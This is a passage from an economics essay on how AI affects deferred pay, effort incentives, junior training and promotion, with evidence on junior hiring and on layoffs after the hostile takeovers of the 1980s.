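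Insurance against AI would also be hard to enforce. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a firm tempted to cut wages in a slump holds back because it would then lose the benefit of paying below-market wages in the next boom. If AI permanently lowers the value of a job, the firm can't expect another boom in that kind of work. It could afford the insurance here, since paying the full $1.2 million would still leave it $600,000 better off, but it would have little selfish reason to pay.

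Dismissing the employee is efficient only if his time is worth more than $30,000 elsewhere, because keeping him saves the firm the $30,000 that the AI system would cost. If he can produce $60,000 at another firm, total output rises by $30,000 a year when he moves. If he is 58 and can find only part-time work worth $20,000, it would be more efficient for him to stay.

In principle, the firm and the older worker could agree on a new wage between $20,000 and $30,000, with the deferred balance paid separately. Shleifer and Summers explained why such talks can fail. In their example, flight attendants are worth $10 an hour to their airline and could earn $5 elsewhere, and a new owner stops paying them the agreed $15. Only the owner knows that they are worth $10, so the attendants may hold out for more than the owner will pay and end up leaving for $5, although both sides would have gained from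 a wage between $5 and $10. After a breach, workers have even less reason to believe the employer's figures.

### Claims that workers can't check

A firm's reputation protects workers only if people can tell when the firm has broken its word. Neumark and Stock considered a firm whose workers can't observe demand for its product. Such a firm has a reason to claim falsely that demand has dropped and that older workers must therefore retire early. If the workers never learn the truth, the firm's reputation suffers little.

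AI offers a similar excuse. A firm can claim that a new system does the work of a whole department, and the people who have just left can't test that claim. Suppose the system doesn't work and the firm quietly replaces employees on $120,000 a year with contractors on $100,000. It saves $20,000 a year on each, all of it deferred pay. From outside, this can look much like a real replacement by AI. It may take a year or more for new hiring to reveal the difference, and by then the firm can blame the technology for falling short.

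Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser describe a model by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek in which only the firm knows when money is expensive and bonuses are hard to afford. If workers accepted every excuse, the firm would always claim that bonuses were hard to afford. In the best arrangement available, workers gradually reduce their effort while the firm pays no bonuses, and return to full effort when it pays a large one. The firm therefore loses output even when its excuse is true. If employees respond to AI layoffs in the same way, a firm that truly no longer needs some of its staff could lose effort from the rest.

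Neumark and Stock thought that laws against age discrimination could make false claims less profitable. Under such a law, a firm that wants to dismiss expensive older workers also has to dismiss some younger ones, who are paid less than they produce. To test this, they compared American states that passed these laws before the federal government did with states that hadn't. Pay rose more steeply with age for people who entered the labour market under the laws. This suggests that workers accept more deferred pay when they are less afraid of losing it. But the laws could also encourage workers to invest in skills, which would make pay rise more steeply too.

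### Better monitoring makes deferral less necessary

If AI monitoring raised a shirker's chance of being caught from 10% to 50%, the no-shirk condition implies that a worker would need to risk losing only $20,000, instead of $100,000, to be deterred from shirking.

This makes the bargain safer for people who join after the change. If the firm deferred only a fifth as much as before, it would pay them $96,000 a year in the first half of their careers and $104,000 in the second. The largest balance would be $80,000, and 100 workers spread evenly over the career would have $4 million at stake between them instead of $20 million.

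Workers who joined earlier are in a worse position because they have already built up balances under the old terms, and the firm now has less need of the trust that protected them. For example, better monitoring might reduce the value of trust from $15,000 per worker a year to $5,000. At a firm with 100 workers, trust would then be worth $10 million over 20 years, which is enough to protect $4 million in new balances but not $20 million in old ones.

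In a 2024 OECD survey cited in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), about 90% of American firms reported monitoring their workers in some way, and 72% tracked the speed of work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to show that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours. It attributes part of the increase to AI-enabled monitoring, which makes it easier for employers to tie pay to effort. Neither finding shows that monitoring has led firms to reduce deferred pay.

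AI can also make effort harder to judge. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models research assistants who accept low pay because they expect a strong recommendation letter from their professor. Good work used to be evidence of effort and ability, but an assistant can now use a chatbot to produce polished routine work with little thought. Wang calls this "effort laundering", and it means the professor has to judge original contributions instead. If this reduced a shirker's chance of being caught from 10% to 5%, the worker in the running example would need to have $200,000 at stake, instead of $100,000, to be deterred from shirking. AI probably makes monitoring easier in jobs where software can record each step, and harder where managers see only a finished document.

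Firms can also use recordings of employees at work to train the AI that replaces them. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, workers decide how much of their know-how to use on the job, where the firm can record it and train an AI system on the recordings. When the two sides bargain over pay in the next period, the AI can do some of the work even if the job is empty, so wages fall. Workers who expect this hold back what they know. The loss can leave the firm worse off than if AI had never existed, in which case it would gain from a believable promise not to train AI on its workers' data. As with deferred pay, the worker contributes early and depends on the firm's good faith later.

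Their survey experiment suggests that workers do think this way. They showed each of 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work, only one of which explained that monitoring data can train these systems. People who saw that video said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to avoid documenting their work. Among people with useful information in private messages or their own AI prompts, those who saw it were about 6% less willing to share any of that information with their employer. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently when a manager asks.

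### A model of AI and effort

In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) give the most detailed theory of how AI affects incentives at work. They assume that AI makes adequate work much easier to produce but excellent work only a little easier. They base this on studies of writing, customer support and other tasks, in which less skilled workers tended to gain most from AI.

A worker in their model chooses high or low effort, which costs him c_H or c_L. High effort always produces a good result. Low effort produces one with probability p and otherwise produces nothing. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and the worker's pay can't fall below zero. To make high effort worthwhile, the firm must pay at least the following amount for a good result:

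w = (c_H − c_L) / (1 − p)

This resembles the no-shirk condition. The numerator is what the worker saves by putting in less effort, and 1 − p is the chance that low effort shows. If AI reduces c_L more than it reduces c_H, the numerator grows and the required wage rises.

Suppose a good result is worth $100,000 a year. High effort always produces one, and low effort does so 80% of the time. High effort costs the worker the equivalent of $20,000 and low effort costs $10,000, so the firm must pay $10,000/0.2, or $50,000, to get high effort. Suppose the worker's best alternative is worth $25,000 a year to him. A $50,000 job leaves him with $30,000 after the cost of effort, and the firm makes $50,000. If the firm accepted low effort, it would need to pay him only $35,000, but output would average $80,000 and profit $45,000. The firm therefore offers what Fahn, Li and Sun call a good job, with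 high effort and high pay.

If AI reduces the cost of high effort to $19,000 and of low effort to $8,000, the wage needed for high effort rises to $55,000, which leaves the firm a profit of $45,000. Low effort now requires a wage of only $33,000 and yields a profit of $47,000, so the firm switches to a bad job, with low effort and low pay. Although AI has made every kind of work easier, both sides are worse off. The firm's profit has dropped from $50,000 to $47,000, and the worker's gain after effort has dropped from $30,000 to $25,000.

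The outcome depends on how good the worker's alternatives are. With the same numbers, the model gives these results:

| Value of the worker's best alternative | Job before AI | Job after AI | Firm's profit | Worker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | Bad | Bad | Rises | Unchanged |
| $20,000 to $22,000 | Good | Bad | Rises | Worse |
| $22,000 to $27,000 | Good | Bad | Falls | Worse |
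| $27,000 to $35,000 | Good | Good | Falls | Better |
| $35,000 to $36,000 | Good | Good | Rises | Better |
| Above $36,000 | Good | Good | Rises | Unchanged |

A firm that loses profit because of AI would rather not have it, but may have no choice. Workers can use chatbots without telling anyone, and each has a reason to as long as their pay stays the same. Fahn, Li and Sun cite a survey in which employees at more than 90% of firms used personal AI tools, while only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to a language model.

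The extended model covers a whole labour market. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them. Workers then find it harder to get another job, which makes bad jobs more attractive for other firms to offer. The market can settle on good jobs or bad jobs depending on what most firms are doing, and AI can make it impossible to settle on good ones. Under some conditions, total employment also falls.

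The model doesn't include deferred pay, because the worker's wage in each period is for that period's result and no deferred balance builds up. In the labour-market version, the firm commits to the same terms in every period until the job ends, and renegotiation is ruled out. The firm can offer a worse job after AI arrives, but it makes no promise about later pay that it could break.

The idea about effort does apply to deferred pay. If AI raised a worker's gain from shirking from $10,000 to $11,000, and the chance of being caught was 10%, the worker would have to stand to lose $110,000 instead of $100,000 to be deterred. The firm would have to defer more pay, or it might give up on careful work and offer recruits a simpler job with level pay, which would end the bargain for new workers without any breach.

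In Fahn, Li and Sun's model, better alternatives for workers help preserve good jobs by making bad jobs more expensive to fill. This result carries over less well to jobs where the threat of dismissal keeps people working. Better alternatives also make those jobs harder to preserve, because workers who can easily find another job have less to lose from dismissal.

### Workers who expect a breach

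Suppose the worker in year 20 expects a 10% chance each year of dismissal without compensation. The firm has promised him an extra $20,000 a year for 20 years, or $400,000. He has a 90% chance of receiving the first payment, an 81% chance of receiving the second and a 12% chance of receiving the last. His expected total is about $158,000.

The firm would have to promise him about $50,600 a year more than he produces, instead of $20,000, to bring the expected value back to $400,000. But it would then gain more by dismissing him, so recruits are likely to ask for their pay sooner.

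Doubt also weakens the incentive to work. The extra pay the worker expects to lose by shirking falls below the necessary $100,000 after year 32 instead of year 35, so the firm loses three years of reliable effort or has to find another way to secure it.

Shleifer and Summers thought that when workers see others lose promised pay, they may trust their own employer less, even if it has kept its promises. Employers then have to write expensive formal contracts, pay more now or do without the benefits of long-term bargains. The firm that broke its promise bears only part of this harm, so it has too little reason to avoid causing it.

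*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) studies people who care whether their own work makes a difference. A machine that could do their job makes it less meaningful to them, even if the firm never uses the machine. New recruits can ask for higher pay to make up for this, but workers on existing wage contracts bear the loss themselves, up to the amount by which the job is better than their alternatives. Deferred pay would tend to increase that amount, because a worker with $400,000 still to collect has a strong reason to stay in a job he no longer enjoys.

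### When AI makes experience more valuable

AI can also protect the bargain by making long-serving workers more productive. If it raised the value of the worker's annual output in the second half of his career from $100,000 to $130,000, the firm would lose $10,000 a year by dismissing him, because his wage is $120,000. He wouldn't need to rely on the firm's concern for its reputation to keep his job.

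American wage data provide some evidence of this. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared 205 occupations by their AI exposure and their experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The typical premium is 40%, but it is more than 100% in law and credit analysis. A standard increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower after 2022 in occupations with no experience premium, and 0.2 percentage points higher in those with premiums near the top of the range. Davis suggests that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job.

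These differences are small, and average wages can mislead because a firm that stops hiring juniors will see its average wage rise even if nobody gets a raise. Higher output protects experienced staff only while AI can't do the rest of their work.

Firms may also replace fewer people than the technology allows. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence, each seeing whether the person before made an effort. If one shirks, everyone after them shirks too, and fear of setting this off keeps people working. An AI system in the sequence always does its task, so shirking no longer spreads past it. The firm then has to pay some of the remaining workers more, and it may do best to leave some of its AI capacity unused and keep more people. Pay in this model depends on whether the project succeeds, so the model doesn't cover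 deferred balances.

For now, the decline in hiring looks too small to make breaking the bargain profitable for a typical firm. According to a 2026 Dallas Fed analysis of Texas job postings, existing firms more exposed to AI had reduced their postings by 8–9% by early 2026. If a firm with 100 workers cut its hiring by 9% permanently and nothing else changed, it would eventually have 91 workers. Trust would then be worth $27.3 million over 20 years, still well above the $20 million the firm could avoid paying. Some firms may have cut hiring much more than the average, and some of those could already be below the break-even point of 67 workers.

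## Can junior workers still earn their way up when AI does junior work?

Most long careers begin with a junior job, and juniors have usually accepted wages below the value of their routine work in return for training and a chance of promotion. If AI can do that work for almost nothing, juniors have less to offer, and firms may stop hiring them. Fewer people would then get the chance to begin a long career, though firms would not have broken a promise to anyone already employed.

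### Paying for training with routine work

Gary Becker observed that firms are reluctant to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the employee once he has them. So the junior usually pays, by accepting a wage below his marginal product while he learns. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers the associate's salary and the cost of training. Juniors can also offer extra effort in return for training. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) shows that the best contract for the employer makes an apprentice with no cash work inefficiently hard, as well as for low wages.

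Training reduces the deferred pay a firm owes a junior worker. Suppose a junior adds $100,000 a year to revenue, earns $60,000 and receives training worth $25,000 a year to him. The training makes up for most of the $40,000 gap between the revenue he adds and his pay. The remaining $15,000 a year is deferred pay, which he will recover if the firm promotes him. After three years the firm owes him $45,000 in deferred pay, although he has earned $120,000 less than he added to revenue.

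### Promotion as a tournament

Lazear and Sherwin Rosen described promotion as a tournament in 1981. In their simplest case, two employees compete for one better-paid post. Output depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the firm promotes whoever produces more. It only has to know who came first, which is often easier than measuring what each person produced. If the winner earns W₁ and the loser W₂, each employee works up to the point where

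g × (W₁ − W₂) = C′(e)

g is how much a little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning, and C′(e) is his marginal cost of effort. When luck matters more, g is smaller and the firm needs a bigger pay gap to get the same effort.

Suppose promotion brings an extra $50,000 a year for 20 years, or $1 million ignoring interest, and years of hard work raise a junior's chance of promotion from 10% to 20%. The hard work is then worth $100,000 to him. Its value falls to $50,000 if the firm halves the number of senior posts and the two chances fall to 5% and 10%, or if the number of posts stays the same but he expects AI to take over the senior job after ten years. If both happen, it falls to $25,000. A junior who would need at least $60,000 to put in that effort would work hard in the first case but not in the other three.

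The firm could restore the incentive by raising senior pay, provided that seniors using AI are productive enough to justify it. Having fewer senior posts can also encourage juniors to work harder if nearly everyone would otherwise be promoted regardless of performance. But in many professions, as in the accounting firms that Rubens and Silveira studied, the chance of promotion is already low.

Tournaments also make a firm's promises easier to believe. James Malcomson pointed out in 1984 that a firm committed to filling a fixed number of senior posts has to pay the higher wage to somebody, so it gains nothing by pretending everyone performed badly. AI weakens this protection if it lets existing seniors cover more work, because the firm can then leave senior posts empty and blame the technology.

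### Why experts teach slowly

Garicano and Luis Rayo have studied the training half of the bargain in the most detail. They began with a world without AI in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In their model, an expert has knowledge that would be useful at any firm. A novice has no knowledge or money, and can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. If the expert taught him everything on the first day, he could leave without giving anything in return. The expert therefore teaches gradually and keeps what the novice produces in the meantime.

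Let F be the yearly output of a fully trained person, r the interest rate and T the length of training in years. The novice stays only if waiting for the rest of the knowledge is worth at least as much as leaving with what he has. The expert gives him just enough to make the two equal, so his output t years into training is

F e^(−r(T−t))

His output grows at the interest rate until he knows everything. Discounted back to the start, each year of his work is worth F e^(−rT) to the expert, and the whole of his training is worth

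T × F e^(−rT)

A longer training period gives the expert more years of output, but makes each year worth less. The best compromise is a training period of T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The novice then starts with enough free knowledge to produce F/e, about 37% of a trained person's output (e is about 2.72). Garicano and Rayo named this the "1/e rule" in the 2017 version of *Relational knowledge transfers*. The arrangement is wasteful because the expert could teach everything much faster, but without it he would have no reason to teach at all.

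### When AI sets the minimum

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add an automation threshold to this model. AI can do any work below the threshold, so a novice who knows less than the AI system has no useful work to offer in exchange for training. The result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

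If the ratio is above e, a novice who starts at 37% of full output is already above the threshold. The expert can train him on the old schedule, and AI may have made him more productive once trained, so training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. This is what Garicano and Rayo mean when they call such careers guaranteed to be viable.

If the ratio is below e, 37% is not enough to beat the AI system, so the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to exchange for work. Extending the 2013 formulas to this case gives a training period of ln(ratio)/r years. The illustrative figures below assume that a trained person using AI produces $300,000 a year and that the interest rate is 10%.

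| Output at AI's level | Ratio | Novice's starting output | Length of training | Present value of novice's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 4 | $110,000 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| $150,000 | 2 | $150,000 | 6.9 years | $1.04 million |
| $250,000 | 1.2 | $250,000 | 1.8 years | $456,000 |

At a ratio of 4, AI doesn't affect the training schedule. At a ratio of 2, training is three years shorter but almost as profitable. Training is at risk at lower ratios, where there is little left to teach. Suppose it costs the firm $500,000 to recruit a junior and support him until he can do something AI can't. At a ratio of 1.2, the firm would lose $44,000 on each junior, so it would stop hiring them. Garicano (2025) also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that collapse is more likely when the cost of getting juniors started is high.

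A ratio below e therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't make collapse inevitable. If a trained person produced only $200,000 before AI, training that person was worth about $736,000 to the firm, less than training is worth at a ratio of 2 in the table. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. The ratio falls if AI working alone improves faster than trained people working with AI.

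The model also implies that a breach poses little risk to a trainee. At every point in his training, his knowledge is worth as much to him as staying, so if the firm dismissed him halfway through, he could take it elsewhere and be no worse off. AI overtaking him is a greater risk, because his knowledge would then be worth little at any firm. Unlike knowledge, a chance of promotion doesn't transfer to another firm.

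### A temporary freeze or a smaller junior layer

In Garicano and Rayo's model, one expert decides how to train one novice. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, ask instead how many juniors firms need when today's juniors are the source of tomorrow's seniors. Firms have a fixed number of tasks, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. In each period a share q of the juniors learn enough to become seniors, while a share d_l of juniors and d_h of seniors leave. Firms need enough newly qualified seniors to replace those who leave, which fixes the long-run number of juniors per senior at

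S = d_h / [q(1 − d_l)]

Productivity doesn't appear in this formula. If AI makes juniors or seniors more productive, firms employ fewer people but keep the same ratio between the two.

Junior employment can swing sharply before it settles. In one of their simulations, 100 tasks initially require about 43 juniors and 41 seniors. AI then makes seniors 73% more productive and juniors 2% more productive. The existing seniors can now do nearly all the work, so the number of juniors falls to less than one. But 41% of seniors leave each period, and there are almost no juniors to succeed them, so in the next period firms need about 40 juniors again. After some smaller swings, the numbers settle at about 30 juniors and 29 seniors, with almost a third fewer junior jobs than before AI.

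Faster learning, by contrast, permanently lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors because it raises q, the share of juniors who learn enough each period to become seniors. In a second simulation, q is 10% and the work requires about 81 juniors and 11 seniors. If AI raises q to 30%, the work eventually requires 58 juniors and 23 seniors. At 95%, it requires about 30 juniors and 39 seniors, and the pyramid has become what Friebel and colleagues call a diamond.

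Juniors who look for their first job during a hiring freeze do much worse than other groups because they get fewer chances to work and learn. Friebel and colleagues call them a "lost cohort". The next group benefits from the shortage of seniors that the freeze creates. A freeze can also lower the firm's value if seniors promoted from within are more productive than outsiders, because the firm will have fewer of them later. The firm then has a selfish reason to keep recruiting.

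AI can also change how much pay firms defer. Juniors in the model accept low wages because they may later earn a senior's wage. When AI makes seniors more productive, senior pay rises and junior pay falls, so workers gain more from promotion. When AI makes juniors more productive, the opposite happens.

The model leaves out promotion incentives and the cost of firing people. In it, juniors don't choose how hard to work, so an unreliable path to promotion can't discourage them as it would in a tournament model. Firms can also dismiss juniors at no cost. If firing were costly, firms would probably keep more of their existing juniors during a freeze and hire even fewer new ones.

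### Knowledge that nobody passes on

A firm that stops training juniors may also harm people outside it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through experience and can't easily write down. In the model, novices do routine tasks for low pay, learn from the best expert they meet while doing them, and later become experts who pass on what they know. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine saves money but has no reason to consider the later generations who would have learned from that novice. Ide therefore concludes that firms left to themselves will automate too much entry-level work.

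He estimates the possible loss by assuming that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, and that tacit knowledge accounts for 65% of economic growth. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would then reduce annual growth in American output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35 points. In the 30% case, he assumes AI also gives productivity a one-time boost of 7%. Slower growth would cancel that boost within 20 years and leave output about 14% lower in 2100 than without AI.

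Ide describes these as back-of-the-envelope calculations rather than forecasts. They leave out new ideas that AI helps people find, which is a serious omission given how much AI has recently contributed to mathematics and biology. The results also depend on routine tasks being useful training, and some probably aren't. AI assistants could replace part of the lost expertise, although Ide finds that they may also give novices less reason to learn.

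### What has happened to junior hiring

The best-known evidence is from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to compare employment in occupations with high and low AI exposure within each age group. In its August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job loss.

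The 19% measures how far employment of young workers fell in the most exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. According to their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), it fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so about half of the gap comes from that growth. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and in those that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. This pattern is roughly what Garicano and Rayo's threshold would predict.

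*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms rather than occupations. The May 2026 version uses the résumés of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. It counts a firm as an AI adopter if the firm has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its operations. It finds that junior employment "declines sharply" after adoption. Comparing firms in this way gets closer to their actual use of AI, but firms that advertise for integrators may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring. For example, they may have expanded too quickly a few years earlier.

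Danish evidence is less alarming. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to administrative records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Friebel and colleagues reported in 2026 that early-career employment in Denmark was falling, but that firms adopting AI had mostly reorganised tasks rather than cut staff. If adopters aren't making the cuts, something other than AI may explain much of the decline.

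Several researchers replied in 2026 with other explanations, which *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises. Lambert and Schindler point out that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home, and that the link between AI and junior hiring weakens when they account for both. Fairlie and Wu find no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues find a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and young people's employment, and mainly blame the recession. Ando and colleagues find that job adverts in 110 economies fell more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

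Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present their results as a description of what has happened, not an estimate of AI's effect. AI probably accounts for part of the fall in junior hiring, since the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, but nobody has reliably estimated how much.

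In Rost and Stephany's mid-2026 survey of 1,435 German firms, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger effect on entry-level staff. In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine that their firm needed extra capacity for entry-level work, which they randomly described as either standardised or requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that firms will keep hiring some juniors for work beyond AI's abilities.

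### Withdrawn offers and broken promises

A firm that stops recruiting juniors no longer offers the bargain to newcomers. They may lose a great deal, especially if they chose a degree with that career in mind, but the firm owes them no deferred pay. It does break the bargain with its existing juniors, who have already done their part, if it dismisses them or quietly abandons the promotions it led them to expect.

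So far, firms seem mostly to be offering the bargain to fewer junior workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or losing their jobs. According to Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment at firms adopting AI fell mainly through slower hiring, while promotions of existing staff rose. Friebel and colleagues' first simulation shows a similar pattern, even though its firms can dismiss workers at no cost. Of the roughly 42 junior jobs that disappear when the freeze begins, about 38 would have gone to new recruits, and only about four belong to juniors whom firms dismiss.

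A broken promise could still be hard to see in these data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in pay, but they measure only base pay, which excludes the bonuses and shares that firms often defer. The rise in promotions may not last if seniors using AI can cover more of the work and firms need fewer of them. A firm that has stopped recruiting also has less reason to keep its promises to the juniors it already has, and many of them won't know for years whether it has kept them. Someone who joined a law firm in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, would not normally be considered for partnership before 2030.

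## Did the takeovers of the 1980s take promised pay from workers?

AI is too new to show how employers will treat large amounts of deferred pay once they can profit by not paying it. The closest past test is the wave of hostile takeovers in the United States in the 1980s, when bidders tried to buy companies against the wishes of their boards. Many of the companies were solvent and could have kept their promises to workers. After some of these takeovers, senior staff lost their jobs and workers lost pensions they had expected. But these losses explain only a small part of what the buyers paid, and companies that were not taken over often made the same cuts.

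### Why a new owner might break old promises

The buyers paid a takeover premium over what the shares had been worth before the bid. Economists such as Michael Jensen saw the premium as a measure of how much better the new owners would run the company. Shleifer and Summers replied that much of it could be money taken from workers and suppliers. If a company paid workers what it had promised only because its managers were loyal to them, a bidder could buy the shares, replace the managers and stop the payments.

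Such a takeover would be hostile because managers who felt bound by their promises would resist it. It also had to come as a surprise, because workers who expected it would not have accepted deferred pay.

Shleifer and Summers illustrated the possible stakes with a firm that has yearly sales of $100 and spends $70 on wages and $20 on materials, leaving $10 in profit. At a 10% cost of capital, the firm is worth $100. Overpaying workers by 5% would cost it $3.50 a year, or 35% of its profit, and so lower its value by 35%. By the same arithmetic, a new owner who cut the $70 wage bill by 5% would raise the firm's value by 35%. Bad investment would do less damage. If the firm put half its profit every year into projects worth only half their cost, its value would fall by 25%. Because wages are so much larger than profits, breaking a small promise to workers could pay for a typical takeover premium,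 though the example doesn't establish how often this happened.

Shleifer and Summers's main case was Carl Icahn's purchase of the airline TWA in 1985, for which he paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million. He then cut pilots' pay by about 30% and machinists' by 15%. Within three months he had also replaced about 2,500 of the 6,000 flight attendants, who earned $35,000 on average, with recruits who earned $18,000. Shleifer and Summers put the total saving at $200 million a year or more. Even at a discount rate of 25%, which allows for the airline's risky future, that saving was worth $800 million, or at least twice the premium.

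TWA's workers clearly lost a great deal, but what they lost may not have been deferred pay. The airline had set their wages while the government still regulated the industry, so the wages may have been above the market rate. Shleifer and Summers accepted that the case did not fit their model. They thought TWA's old managers had resisted Icahn to save their own jobs, and suspected that the airline became more efficient under him.

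### Layoffs after 62 hostile bids

Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, studied all 62 takeover contests between 1984 and 1986 that began with a hostile bid and had a price of at least $50 million. They searched newspapers and company reports for layoffs at the target in the calendar year of the takeover and the two after it, and found layoffs in 28 cases. In the 21 cases where they could count the layoffs, the average target laid off 1,262 people, or 5.7% of its workforce.

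The figure averages about 2% across all the targets, including those with no reported layoffs. Bhagat and colleagues matched each target with a company of similar size in the same industry, and the average for those companies was only 0.5%. The targets had also reported far fewer layoffs in the two years before the bids. Takeover bids therefore probably caused many of the job losses, although fewer than 30,000 people in the whole sample lost their jobs.

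White-collar staff, nearly all of them managers and professionals, were 20% to 70% more likely than blue-collar workers to be laid off, depending on whether average or median layoffs are compared. At AMF, a conglomerate, 350 of the 400 senior managers and head-office staff lost their jobs. Such employees are often owed a lot of deferred pay because their work is hard to monitor. Shleifer and Summers suggested that a head-office employee with little to do might be collecting a reward for earlier service. But a merged company needs only one head office, so some of these dismissals may have been efficient as well as a breach of the bargain.

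Bhagat and colleagues then estimated how much of the premium the layoffs could pay for. They counted the full cost of employing the dismissed workers as a saving, as if those workers had produced nothing. The savings would cover about 11% of the premium in an average contest if they lasted five years, and about 26% if they were permanent. Both figures would halve if the workers had produced half of what they cost. Most of the premium must have come from another source. Companies in similar lines of business ended up with 72% of the assets that changed hands, so consolidating an industry seems to have been a more common aim than saving on wages.

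The results also differed depending on who won the contest. In some cases a friendlier buyer, known as a "white knight", bought the target instead of the hostile bidder, and in others the target stayed independent.

| Outcome of the bid | Number of targets | Average share of workforce laid off | Share of premium covered by five years' savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bidder won | 30 | 0.9% | 11% |
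| White knight bought the target | 20 | 1.75% | 5.9% |
| Target stayed independent | 12 | 6.3% | 18.6% |

Layoffs were highest where loyal managers kept control, but they should have been lowest there if those managers were what protected workers. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that managers who had fought off one bid were still under pressure to raise profits before the next. With only 12 companies in this group, a few large cases matter a lot. Phillips Petroleum, for example, laid off 24% of its workforce, but it also had to cope with the fall in oil prices in 1986. The treatment of head offices fits the theory better, since hostile bidders closed or sold 10 of them after their 30 successful takeovers, and Bhagat and colleagues found no case of a white knight doing so.

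### Did the buyers target deferred pay?

A layoff breaks the bargain only if the firm still owed the worker deferred pay, and newspaper reports don't show whether it did. In *Hostile Takeovers and Expropriation of Extramarginal Wages*, Neumark and Sharpe (1992) looked for companies likely to be paying older workers more than their marginal product. They used census data to estimate how steeply pay rose with age in each industry and how many older workers it employed, then tested whether companies in industries with steep pay and older workforces attracted more hostile bids between 1979 and 1989. These companies were somewhat more likely to be targets, but the link was often statistically insignificant once Neumark and Sharpe controlled for differences in company finances. Industry averages are also a poor measure of what any one company owes its staff.

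In *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1992) used individual employers' pay records from a salary survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland ran in three cities from 1980 to 1991. For each of 133 employers, they measured how much more the higher grades of a job paid than the lower ones, and how many people worked in the higher grades. A buyer who wanted to escape deferred pay would be most attracted to an employer with both a steep pay scale and many senior staff. Such employers were only slightly more likely to experience a hostile takeover, and the difference was not statistically significant.

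The changes after takeovers fit the theory better. Employers cut back on senior positions after hostile takeovers, particularly where pay scales were steep, but not after friendly mergers. In the version Gokhale and colleagues (1995) later published, pay also rose less steeply with seniority after hostile takeovers of employers with relatively senior workforces. Hostile buyers may therefore have reduced deferred pay even if that wasn't why they bid.

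The sample included only seven hostile takeovers, and only six had data from both before and after, so one or two unusual companies could have produced the result. "Senior" here refers to a worker's grade, not years of service. Gokhale and colleagues interviewed personnel officers at five of the seven companies, and all described cuts to middle management that continued for up to three years after the takeover. The companies often encouraged people to leave by offering early retirement or severance payments based on seniority. These payments may have repaid part of the deferred pay, in which case the dismissals were less of a breach than the job figures suggest.

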